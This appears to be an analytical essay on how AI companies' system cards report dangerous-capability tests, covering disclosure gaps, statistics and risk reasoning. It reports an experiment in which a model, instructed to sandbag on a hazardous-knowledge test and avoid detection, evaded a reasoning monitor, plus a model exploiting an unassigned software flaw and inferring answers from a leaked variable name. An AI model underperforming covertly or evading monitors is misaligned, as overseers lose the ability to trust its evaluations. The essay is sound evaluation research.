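Reports vary widely in length. Campsie and colleagues gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, or about 21,600 per document, but they put the average for "system cards" at about 30,700. Both figures can be right if the second excludes the shorter documents that companies call model cards. If 15 of the 22 were system cards, for instance, those would total about 460,000 words and the other seven would average around 2,200. The actual split may differ, but a gap that large is plausible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026)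 has seven pages and fewer than 2,000 words, while Free Systems lists GPT-6 Astra's card at 28,000. Astra's is the longest OpenAI card in the collection, and Anthropic's reports are even longer on average.

A report's length is a poor guide to how well it would score against a standard. System cards cover many subjects, including coding ability, the model's general behaviour and the reasons for releasing it, and a company can add 10,000 words on any of these without disclosing anything more about its ChemBio tests. Many of the details that STREAM requires would add only a sentence each.

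Long reports can also be hard to interpret and compare. Campsie and colleagues note that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz often writes book-length analyses of individual cards, in effect reconstructing the evidence for other readers. They also find the cards hard to compare, because companies choose different tests or run the same test with different tools and settings. A policymaker with 30,000 words from each of two companies may still be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

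A very short report has room for only so much information. The frontier safety section of the Gemini 3.5 Flash card is a few short paragraphs long. In it, Google says that it ran additional cybersecurity tests and that the model stayed below the critical level, but it doesn't name the tests or give a score. The section also has no ChemBio benchmark results, so someone applying STREAM would have nothing to grade.

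Google's short cards leave out material that the company has published elsewhere. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data, known limitations and evaluation methods, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for frontier safety. The page count of one card therefore understates what Google has disclosed about the series, although under STREAM the card would get no credit for the other documents. The fullest of these is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In late July 2026, it was still the only full safety report for any model on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page.

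### What counts as a new model

Companies update their models constantly and aren't expected to publish a full report for every change. It is hard to decide which changes are large enough to need one, and the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think shows that this decision can matter a lot.

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses more computing time on hard problems. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. As Gallagher quotes it, Google's safety framework called for new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson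 said that Google had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out the same month. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would mean the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes this plausible. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, for a speech-translation model, also hints at it by citing an evaluation of "Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think mode", which shows that Google tested that combination at some point. But this doesn't establish which model Deep Think used on February 12, or whether Google had finished the test by then.

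The critics have a reasonable case even if the spokesperson was right about the underlying model. Tests of Gemini 3 Pro cover Deep Think only if the testers allowed the model a similar amount of computing time. Google DeepMind had also given the mode its own report before, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). In a document for the February update, Google DeepMind explained where the benchmark scores came from, noting for example that the ARC Prize organisation had verified the ARC-AGI-2 score. Readers wanted a similar account of the additional safety evaluations.

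In Google's defence, ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and a model can get much better at those without becoming more useful to a bioterrorist. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also exaggerates the effect of the update, since earlier versions of Deep Think already had extra computing time. Outsiders can't tell how much either point matters without the results of the additional evaluations.

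Google revised its framework two months later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To decide, Google looks at the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and it may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

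Gallagher quotes only the first condition from the earlier framework. The second would let Google agree that Deep Think had improved enormously and still conclude that it needed no full assessment. A condition like this makes sense, because an update that only improves translation shouldn't trigger new bioweapons tests. But outsiders can see a jump in benchmark scores, not what Google believes about its own risk case. The wording of such frameworks matters for other developers too, since California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

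Google applies this kind of reasoning in its cards for smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none of the critical levels, and notes that Flash is less capable. This argument is sound as long as Flash is also weaker in biology, hacking and the other dangerous areas.

The argument for Gemini 3.5 Flash is less convincing. Google acknowledges that this model "excels at agents and coding", so rather than call it weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, it claims the model has no meaningful new capabilities "with respect to Frontier Safety". Skill with agents and coding is useful for hacking, and earlier Gemini 3 models had already reached the level at which Google looks more closely at cyber risk. Google was right to run the extra cyber tests, but readers would especially want to see scores in this area.

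Even a brief statement of this kind is useful. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covered three speech models that few people would suspect of being dangerous. The card names the model they are built on and the two more capable models that Google had tested for frontier safety, and says the speech models add no relevant capabilities. If Google had published a similar paragraph about Deep Think on February 12, people would have had much less to argue about.

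OpenAI gave a broader reason for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model", which a company can say about anything weaker than its best. The label is also a poor guide to the risk of specialised models. When Google announced its plan for one full report per family, an expert warned in Fortune that versions tailored to coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI has not exempted specialised models from reporting. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a safety report of at least 29 pages.

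Models that a company uses only in-house are the least settled case. They can still cause harm, for instance if someone steals them or they go wrong while doing AI research for the company. Google's framework partly addresses this. It provides for risk checks throughout a model's development, and for models that reach its AI research thresholds, it requires an acceptable level of risk before "high-risk internal deployment" as well as before external release. For misuse risks, it requires Google to judge its deployment safeguards sufficient before an external release, but not before internal use. Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk external releases, such as to a small group of trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the risk. Outsiders may not know that an in-house model exists, and without a launch date they can't say that its report is late.

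## What later reports disclose about how tests were run

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model and a year after STREAM came out. The card reports how many questions each of its four laboratory-skills tests had and how well human experts did on them. It doesn't give the number of times OpenAI ran these tests or the uncertainty of the scores.

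The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about four of the card's dangerous-capability tests. SecureBio's virology test and ProtocolQA both cover laboratory troubleshooting. In the AAV test, the model predicts how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks.

This is a reading of selected tests from one company, not an independent scoring. It covers the card's text but not its charts. All four tests are in a chapter that starts on page 71 of OpenAI's PDF edition.

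| Detail | Virology test | ProtocolQA, open-ended | AAV prediction | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section of the card | 10.1.1.1.1 | 10.1.1.1.2 | 10.1.1.2.1 | 10.1.2.1 |
| Number and type of items | 322 questions, each with 4 to 10 statements to judge | 108 short-answer questions | 1,100 virus variants to score | 41 known software flaws |
| Example item | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | One task, described briefly |
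| Grading | Credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one | Grader not named in text | Rank correlation with laboratory results | 16 steps towards a full attack, verified by a grader |
| Model version | "Astra", no checkpoint named | "Astra", no checkpoint named | "Astra", no checkpoint named | "Astra", no checkpoint named |
| Safeguards | Model could refuse; filters not mentioned | Model could refuse; filters not mentioned | Not clear | Not in text |
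| Elicitation | General statement | General statement | 5,000 labelled examples, Python, web search | Source code, patch, debugging tools |
| Number of runs | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | Five attempts per flaw |
| Uncertainty | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text | Not in text |
| Human baseline | 36 virologists, average 22.1% | 19 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile 54% | None; a simple method based on a protein model scored 0.288 | Not in text |

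OpenAI's reporting on the laboratory tests still has two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues highlighted in 2025. It includes no sample question for any of the four tests. On elicitation, OpenAI says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Scaffolding is the software that supports a model during a task. OpenAI repeats its warning from the o3 card that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do.

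OpenAI describes the setup of the AAV test much better. It lists the data and tools the model received, so another team with the same data could build a test close to the original. Scores on the question-and-answer tests also depend on such settings.

A model might also do badly on purpose, and a full description of the prompts wouldn't help much then. To test whether it would notice, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught nearly all of them for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it underperforms deliberately in real tests, but OpenAI concludes that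 it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably.

### Flaws that OpenAI reported in its own tests

OpenAI is most open about weaknesses in the cybersecurity tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the testers gave Astra a description of a V8 flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled a different one and used it to run its own code. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

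The scoring rule also affects what a score of 100% means. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw and awarded full marks if at least one succeeded completely. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get full marks on about 97% of the flaws. Because OpenAI explains the rule, readers can tell that the score isn't the success rate for single attempts.

OpenAI also reports changes it made to other people's tests. For SEC-bench Pro, which contains 183 confirmed flaws in browser engines, OpenAI found that the public grading software could not accurately determine whether an attack worked through the intended flaw. It therefore had another AI agent investigate the cause, and it told the benchmark's maintainer about the change. For ExploitBench, OpenAI says that a revised scoring rule and new software raise scores slightly compared with those in the GPT-5.6 Sol card.

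The grading of some biology tests is harder to follow. A person or a model has to grade the short answers in ProtocolQA, but the text doesn't identify the grader or describe how the grades were checked.

A protein test that OpenAI is retiring shows why the scoring rule matters. For each task, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Astra and a version without refusal training both scored 0.0%. Picking one at random would be right 20% of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model answered, or how OpenAI marked the answers, as well as what the model knew. The text doesn't give the scoring rule.

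OpenAI does disclose another problem with that test. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was only one right answer because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". Few outsiders could have found this without access to the transcripts, and the disclosure is more useful for judging the score than several of the routine details on STREAM's list.

### Changes since the o3 card

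The clearest improvement since OpenAI's o3 card of April 2025 is in the virology test. For Astra, OpenAI switched to the harder format that SecureBio recommends, disclosed the change, and explained when a response earned credit.

Astra scored 56% in the harder format, well ahead of o3's 44%. A reader who didn't know the formats differed would think Astra did slightly worse, because the o3 card reports 59%, which is from the easier format.

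OpenAI has also started to publish the "indicative thresholds" that it kept internal in 2025, which are the scores it compares each result with.

The reporting on ProtocolQA, which appears in both cards, shows less sign of change. The 2026 text still lacks a sample question and a full account of elicitation.

Some of the improvement may also come from replacing tests, since a company's average can rise when it drops a poorly described test, even if it describes the others no better. The ten biology tests in the Astra card's overview do not include OpenAI's Long-form Biorisk Questions, which Reed and colleagues scored lower than ProtocolQA.

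Dropping a test can be sensible. OpenAI is retiring one DNA-design test because its answer key came from another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory results. It worries that a capable model could score well by imitating the other model's mistakes. It is also considering retiring two of the four laboratory tests, because models may have reached the top of the tests' useful range. But readers can follow a trend across years only while a company keeps using the same test, and a company has good reason to replace a test once models do well on it.

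OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, uses headings to separate the biology tests that OpenAI used to assess each risk threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can therefore see which results were supposed to count towards the company's rating.

Corrections have also become easier to see. The Astra card has a dated change log. On September 22, OpenAI used it to announce new scores on HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Testers could make the same kind of mistake in a biology test for weapons risk. OpenAI revised the card on three days in its first month, so anyone who scores a card against a standard should record the date of the version they used.

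### Refusals and model versions

Critics pointed out in 2025 that refusals can hide a model's knowledge. OpenAI publishes two figures for each laboratory test: a raw score that gives no credit for refusals and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success. It calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound.

When SecureBio tests OpenAI's models, it instead leaves out the refused questions and calculates the share of the rest that the model got right. The table shows OpenAI's results under both methods. OpenAI published the raw and adjusted scores, and the other column is calculated from them.

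| Test | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as successes | Expert comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The choice of method changes whether Astra scores above or below the experts on only one test, which covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and the published scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra scores below the experts if refusals count as failures and above them by either of the other two methods.

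The adjusted score becomes less informative as a model refuses more. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it refuses none, its adjusted score is 60%. If safety training then makes it refuse 30 questions at random, it will get about 42 of the other 70 right, and the 30 refusals will bring its adjusted score to 72%, although it has learned nothing. OpenAI warns readers about this problem and attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

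A cleaner approach is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the company hasn't trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its more advanced biology tests, which concern the design of new biological threats. For most of them, it gives separate scores for Astra and the helpful-only version. For the AAV test, it gives only one score and attributes it to Astra. But OpenAI introduces this group of tests by saying that it uses the helpful-only version in areas where it trained its models to refuse, so readers can't be sure which version produced the AAV score.

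Anthropic's model names indicate which safeguards a model has. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its November models, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The names help readers as long as they are used correctly. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on charts in three sections. It also corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 did best on one test, from "max" to "high". If a biology chart mislabeled the model in the same way, readers wouldn't know whether a low score came from the model's limits or its safeguards.

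Anthropic states on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that, unless otherwise noted, safeguards were on for the general benchmark scores in its table. This setting suits customers, who want to know how the product will perform, but it would be wrong for a dangerous-capability test.

One model name can cover versions that behave very differently, so a refusal rate labelled only with that name doesn't show which version was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with OpenAI's outer filters off, rarely refused requests to help evade biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The whole assessment took less than three weeks.

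### Why the number of questions matters

A test score is an estimate, and with few questions it is a rough one. For a test of *n* questions on which a model gets a share *p* right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge in 2025 had 33 questions. If a model scored 70% on it, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 33), or about 16 percentage points. The model's score on a very large set of similar questions could therefore plausibly be from 54% to 86%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives about 53% to 83%.

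A range that wide could include both a model that falls short of human experts and one that clearly beats them. It also makes progress hard to detect. If the two results are treated as separate samples, a later model would have to score about 90% on the same test before the difference from 70% was clearly more than chance. Comparing the models question by question could detect smaller differences, but outsiders would need each model's result on every question to do it.

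The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. To cut it from 16 points to 5 at a score of 70%, a developer would need about 323 questions, almost exactly the number in SecureBio's virology test.

The same formula gives margins for Astra's raw scores on the four laboratory tests: about 5 points for the virology test, 8 for TroubleshootingBench, 9 for ProtocolQA and 12 for the tacit knowledge test. Readers can calculate these margins because OpenAI disclosed the number of questions in each test, which makes those numbers one of the most valuable details in the card.

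Astra's raw score on ProtocolQA was 41%, clearly below the expert score of 54%. If refusals are counted as successes, its score rises to 45%, and the margin of error extends to nearly 55%, just above the expert score. OpenAI's statement that Astra was below the expert score is still more likely to be right than wrong, but the result is close on the most cautious reading.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't always the case. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and a model that understands a protocol will tend to do well on all three. If a model got all three right or all three wrong on every protocol, the test would in effect have 52 questions, and the margin would be nearly 14 points instead of 8. The true margin is somewhere in between. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI described how it built the test.

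Human scores are uncertain as well. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI compares Astra with the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so the baseline depends on the top two or three people. It could easily move by several points with a different dozen scientists, although a modest change wouldn't erase Astra's lead.

Repeating a test helps with a different source of error. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several runs reduces the effect of that variation. But repeats add no new questions, so if a model tends to give the same answer every time, running 33 questions five times is hardly more informative than running them once.

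OpenAI probably ran the virology test more than once. Each of the 322 questions earns either full credit or none, so a single pass must give a whole number of correct answers, but the reported score of 55.78% works out to 179.6. Five passes would fit both this score and the adjusted one to two decimal places. OpenAI might instead have left some questions out of the calculation. It could have resolved this by stating the number of runs.

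One of the more advanced biology tests may also give a rough idea of how much scores vary. It measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on the human protein SHP2, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. Removing refusal training shouldn't make a model worse at this, so at least some of the gap may be due to chance or a side effect of training. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30, but without the number of runs or a margin of error, readers can't tell whether Astra's lead over it is real progress.

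OpenAI reports these details elsewhere in the same card. For the experiment in which Astra deliberately underperformed on WMDP, it gives the number of questions (400), the number of samples per question (three) and 95% Wilson intervals. Its table of jailbreak resistance also has 95% intervals. Different teams may have written these sections, in which case the gaps in the biology section would be due more to a lack of coordination than to secrecy, and would be easy to fix.

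A small test may reflect scarce data rather than carelessness. Stephen Turner's blog post *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Unpublished results are valuable because no model can have seen them in training, but they are scarce. If a model gave yes-or-no answers and got 70% right, the 95% margin of error would be almost 20 percentage points either way. The model actually gives probabilities, which contain more information, but 21 results are still very few, so OpenAI seems right to call the test exploratory.

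### An audit of published benchmark results

A much larger audit suggests that missing settings are common throughout the field. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as they stood on June 4, 2026. The results came from 30 organisations, including both developers and outside testers. (The project is separate from the similarly named EvalCards, although Ruchira Dhar worked on both.)

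Reuel and colleagues took the results from Every Eval Ever, a public database with a fixed set of fields for each evaluation. Some records come from volunteers, and software converts others from common testing tools and leaderboards. The team matched different names for the same model or benchmark and sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

For each combination, they checked for the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For every test, they looked for the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, they also looked for an evaluation plan and the limits on the evaluation.

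At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. The two extra fields for agentic tests were always missing. These are modest requirements, and the audit didn't cover the random seed or the hardware.

Developers documented their results less fully than third parties did. The database had results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' records had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the third parties' records had 16.6%. Because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, the gap can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document.

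Settings such as temperature appear in exactly 0.0% of the 180 records, which could be a result of how the data reached the database. The audit reads structured records, not system cards, so if a company gives the temperature on page 90 of a PDF and nobody enters it in the database, the audit counts it as missing. If developers were merely careless, a few records would probably contain a setting. A total absence would make more sense if the records came from announcements or leaderboards that list only scores. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are properties of the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. Other platforms would have the same gaps if they used those sources, but the sources may omit settings that developers published elsewhere.

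The Astra card, published three months after the audit, provides a small check on its findings. The card's text on the four laboratory tests gives neither the temperature nor the maximum output length, both of which the audit looked for. For ExploitBench, however, OpenAI describes the task, the tools and the number of attempts, which is at least part of the information that the audit found for no agentic test. On this evidence, the audit is right that developers leave out basic settings, but it probably overstates how little they disclose about agentic tests.

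Another of the audit's headline figures, that the median benchmark had only 3 of 28 desired documentation fields (10.7%), needs more caution. Many of those fields come from machine-written summaries of each benchmark, and the team had matching summaries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a summary were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no summary, the median mostly reflects that gap in the audit's data and is weak evidence of how well people document their tests.

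The audit is more persuasive on why missing settings matter. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain a 14-point gap. The organisations must have run or marked the test differently, but nobody can tell how without the settings.

Such disagreements are hard to count reliably. Reuel and colleagues had scores from more than one organisation for 181 combinations, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They used the same threshold for every test and did not allow for chance, so some differences on small tests may be random. In samples of 200, their name-matching software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some apparent disagreements may come from comparing two different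 tests. These errors should have much less effect on the finding about missing settings, because matching a record to the wrong name doesn't change whether it includes a temperature.

The audit covers benchmarks of all kinds at a single point in time, and few of them concern weapons or hacking. Reuel and colleagues plan to track completeness over time, which could show whether developers' records improve, as long as someone enters the details from their system cards.

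## How reports get from test results to conclusions about risk

A company can describe exactly how it ran a biology test without explaining why it thought a score of 56% was compatible with releasing the model. Seven of STREAM's 28 criteria concern this reasoning, two for individual tests and five for the report as a whole.

The reasoning starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, how, and which of its abilities would help them. In a worked example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. They assume that specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle for many such people, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant. The same test would be much less relevant to a government weapons programme,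 which can hire people with those skills.

A company should also explain how it would interpret a score. At a minimum, it must say whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, or say that the test isn't central to its assessment. For full credit, it must give the score ranges it would treat as evidence, justify them briefly, and say whether it chose them before running the test.

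McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the company would need to test further. The test therefore stops being useful once every new model scores above 60%.

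For the report as a whole, companies should link their overall conclusion to the evidence and say what findings would disprove it. They should also predict how well models will perform in the near future, state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements. These details help readers decide how much to trust the conclusion. For example, if two of a company's five biologists thought a model had crossed a threshold, the decision was close, even if the system card presents it confidently.

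### Thresholds in the 2025 reports

Reed and colleagues found that in spring 2025 Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't say how it would combine the results, and that OpenAI kept its thresholds internal. Epoch AI found no clear threshold for any individual test from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

Outsiders can check whether a published threshold makes sense. In Anthropic's controlled trial on bioweapons, people with only internet access had a baseline score of 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. Epoch AI pointed out that this seems to require a score of 125%. If the scale ends at 100%, a perfect score would be only a fourfold improvement, and no model could cross the threshold.

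Anthropic also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Epoch AI could match this to the fivefold figure only by dividing the gain by the assisted group's score:

(assisted − control) / assisted = (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8

If raw uplift is the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would also need to score more than 100% (25% + 80% = 105%). Scores above 100% may be possible, but Anthropic published neither the scale's range nor the marking scheme. Still, Epoch AI could spot the problem only because Anthropic had published the threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known if its internal thresholds had a similar flaw.

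Developers have a reasonable case for judging the evidence as a whole instead of committing to a numerical rule. The science is young, and experts may disagree about how much weight to give a virology test relative to a red-teaming exercise. A company that had promised to act when three of eight tests passed a threshold might have to act on three tests it had since found to be flawed, or ignore one very alarming result.

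This is why Reed and colleagues ask only for indicative conditions, which don't bind the company. McCaslin and colleagues likewise don't expect any single test to be conclusive. These limits answer most of the objection, but companies are probably still reluctant to publish an indicative number because critics might treat it as a promise.

### Claims that models lacked dangerous abilities

If a company doesn't state what results would rule out a risk, it can call a model safe even when its results seem to suggest otherwise. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all done this.

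OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. OpenAI didn't explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed it.

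Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks. It shared only results from multiple-choice tests, with no human scores. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google considered the model weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger. A few months later, Reed and colleagues made a comparison that put Gemini at or above expert level, which makes this omission serious.

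Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic had been unable to rule out dangerous abilities in Opus 4, so the comparison offered little reassurance. In its earlier report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had written that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the new models were below the test's threshold without mentioning this.

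The cybersecurity claims had similar gaps. OpenAI based its case partly on its models not solving professional-level hacking challenges often enough to be worrying, but it didn't say what success rate would have been worrying. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the challenges without internet access. Stein-Perlman found Google's cyber claim more believable because the scores were low, but Google didn't publish its thresholds either.

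A low score can rule out an ability only if the testers tried hard to draw it out. Stein-Perlman gives several examples, which the post admits are cherry-picked, of testers who apparently hadn't:

| Developer | Test | Developer's first result | Later or outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51, from the evaluation organisation METR |
| Meta | One set of cyber tests | 5% | 100%, from other researchers |
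| Google DeepMind | Its one test of AI research ability | About 0.15 | About 0.72, after Google counted several attempts |

Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. Stein-Perlman suspects that the reason was Anthropic's weaker elicitation.

These criticisms concern the companies' reasoning, and a badly supported conclusion can still be true. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber abilities, even though Meta's tests hadn't shown it.

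Stein-Perlman also called Anthropic's thresholds for the bioweapons trial and the 33 private questions absurd. A commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory and continuous learning that real work does. But the commenter couldn't see how this fitted with Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

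### What the biology tests can show

The same month, Epoch AI asked whether the tests could support any conclusion about bioweapons. It counted how many of each company's biological-risk evaluations were benchmarks, which it defined as closed-ended questions with automatic grading.

| System card | Evaluations | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
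| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Anthropic and Google had the same number of benchmarks, but benchmarks made up a smaller share of Anthropic's evaluations because it also ran six evaluations that weren't benchmarks, including red-teaming and uplift trials. The percentages depend on how one groups the tests. Epoch AI counted four parts of LAB-Bench as one evaluation, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's benchmark share to 7 of 13, or 54%.

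The most common benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the work of making a weapon. Epoch AI considers SecureBio's virology test the most informative, because it covers practical know-how relevant to creating animal viruses. In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct version. The questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, often resemble those in a science quiz.

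Epoch AI concludes, in line with McCaslin and colleagues' example, that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is very ambiguous. By mid-2025, models had close to perfect scores on most of the public benchmarks, so few of those tests could show that a model added little risk.

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons point to obstacles that text-based tests hardly measure, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory and the manual skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. Epoch AI takes both objections seriously but doubts that they are decisive. Expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other bottlenecks, and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work would be better evidence, but they might overstate the help from AI by providing equipment that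 an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by ending too soon.

Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the danger was still plausible. It therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in releasing Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Anthropic said it did so because "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible.

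A company's conclusions about risk depend heavily on where it places the burden of proof. It can require evidence of danger before it adds safeguards, or evidence of safety before it goes without them. The 2025 tests were too weak to provide either, so only the second rule required safeguards. Anthropic applied that rule to Opus 4. OpenAI and Google didn't say which rule they had applied to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their conclusions are hard to defend under the second.

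### From missing abilities to working safeguards

Companies soon stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not governments, create bioweapons. Stein-Perlman described the change that August in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025). OpenAI changed its position about three months after the o3 card, so the "on the cusp" remark was a good forecast.

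A company that concedes its model can give dangerous help must also show that people using the model through its service cannot get that help, and that attackers cannot steal the model's weights, the files that would let them run it without safeguards. The companies differed greatly in what they disclosed about each.

| Company | Models | Preventing misuse through the service | Preventing theft |
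|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Outlined its filters, with decent evidence that they were robust | Claimed protection against most attackers, including organised cybercriminals |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Outlined its filters, with decent evidence that they were robust | Said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but named no type of attacker |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Disclosed almost nothing | Said it met the fairly low security level that its framework recommended |
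| xAI | Grok 4 | Mentioned "filters" and gave refusal rates | Claimed protection against motivated non-state attackers, without justification |

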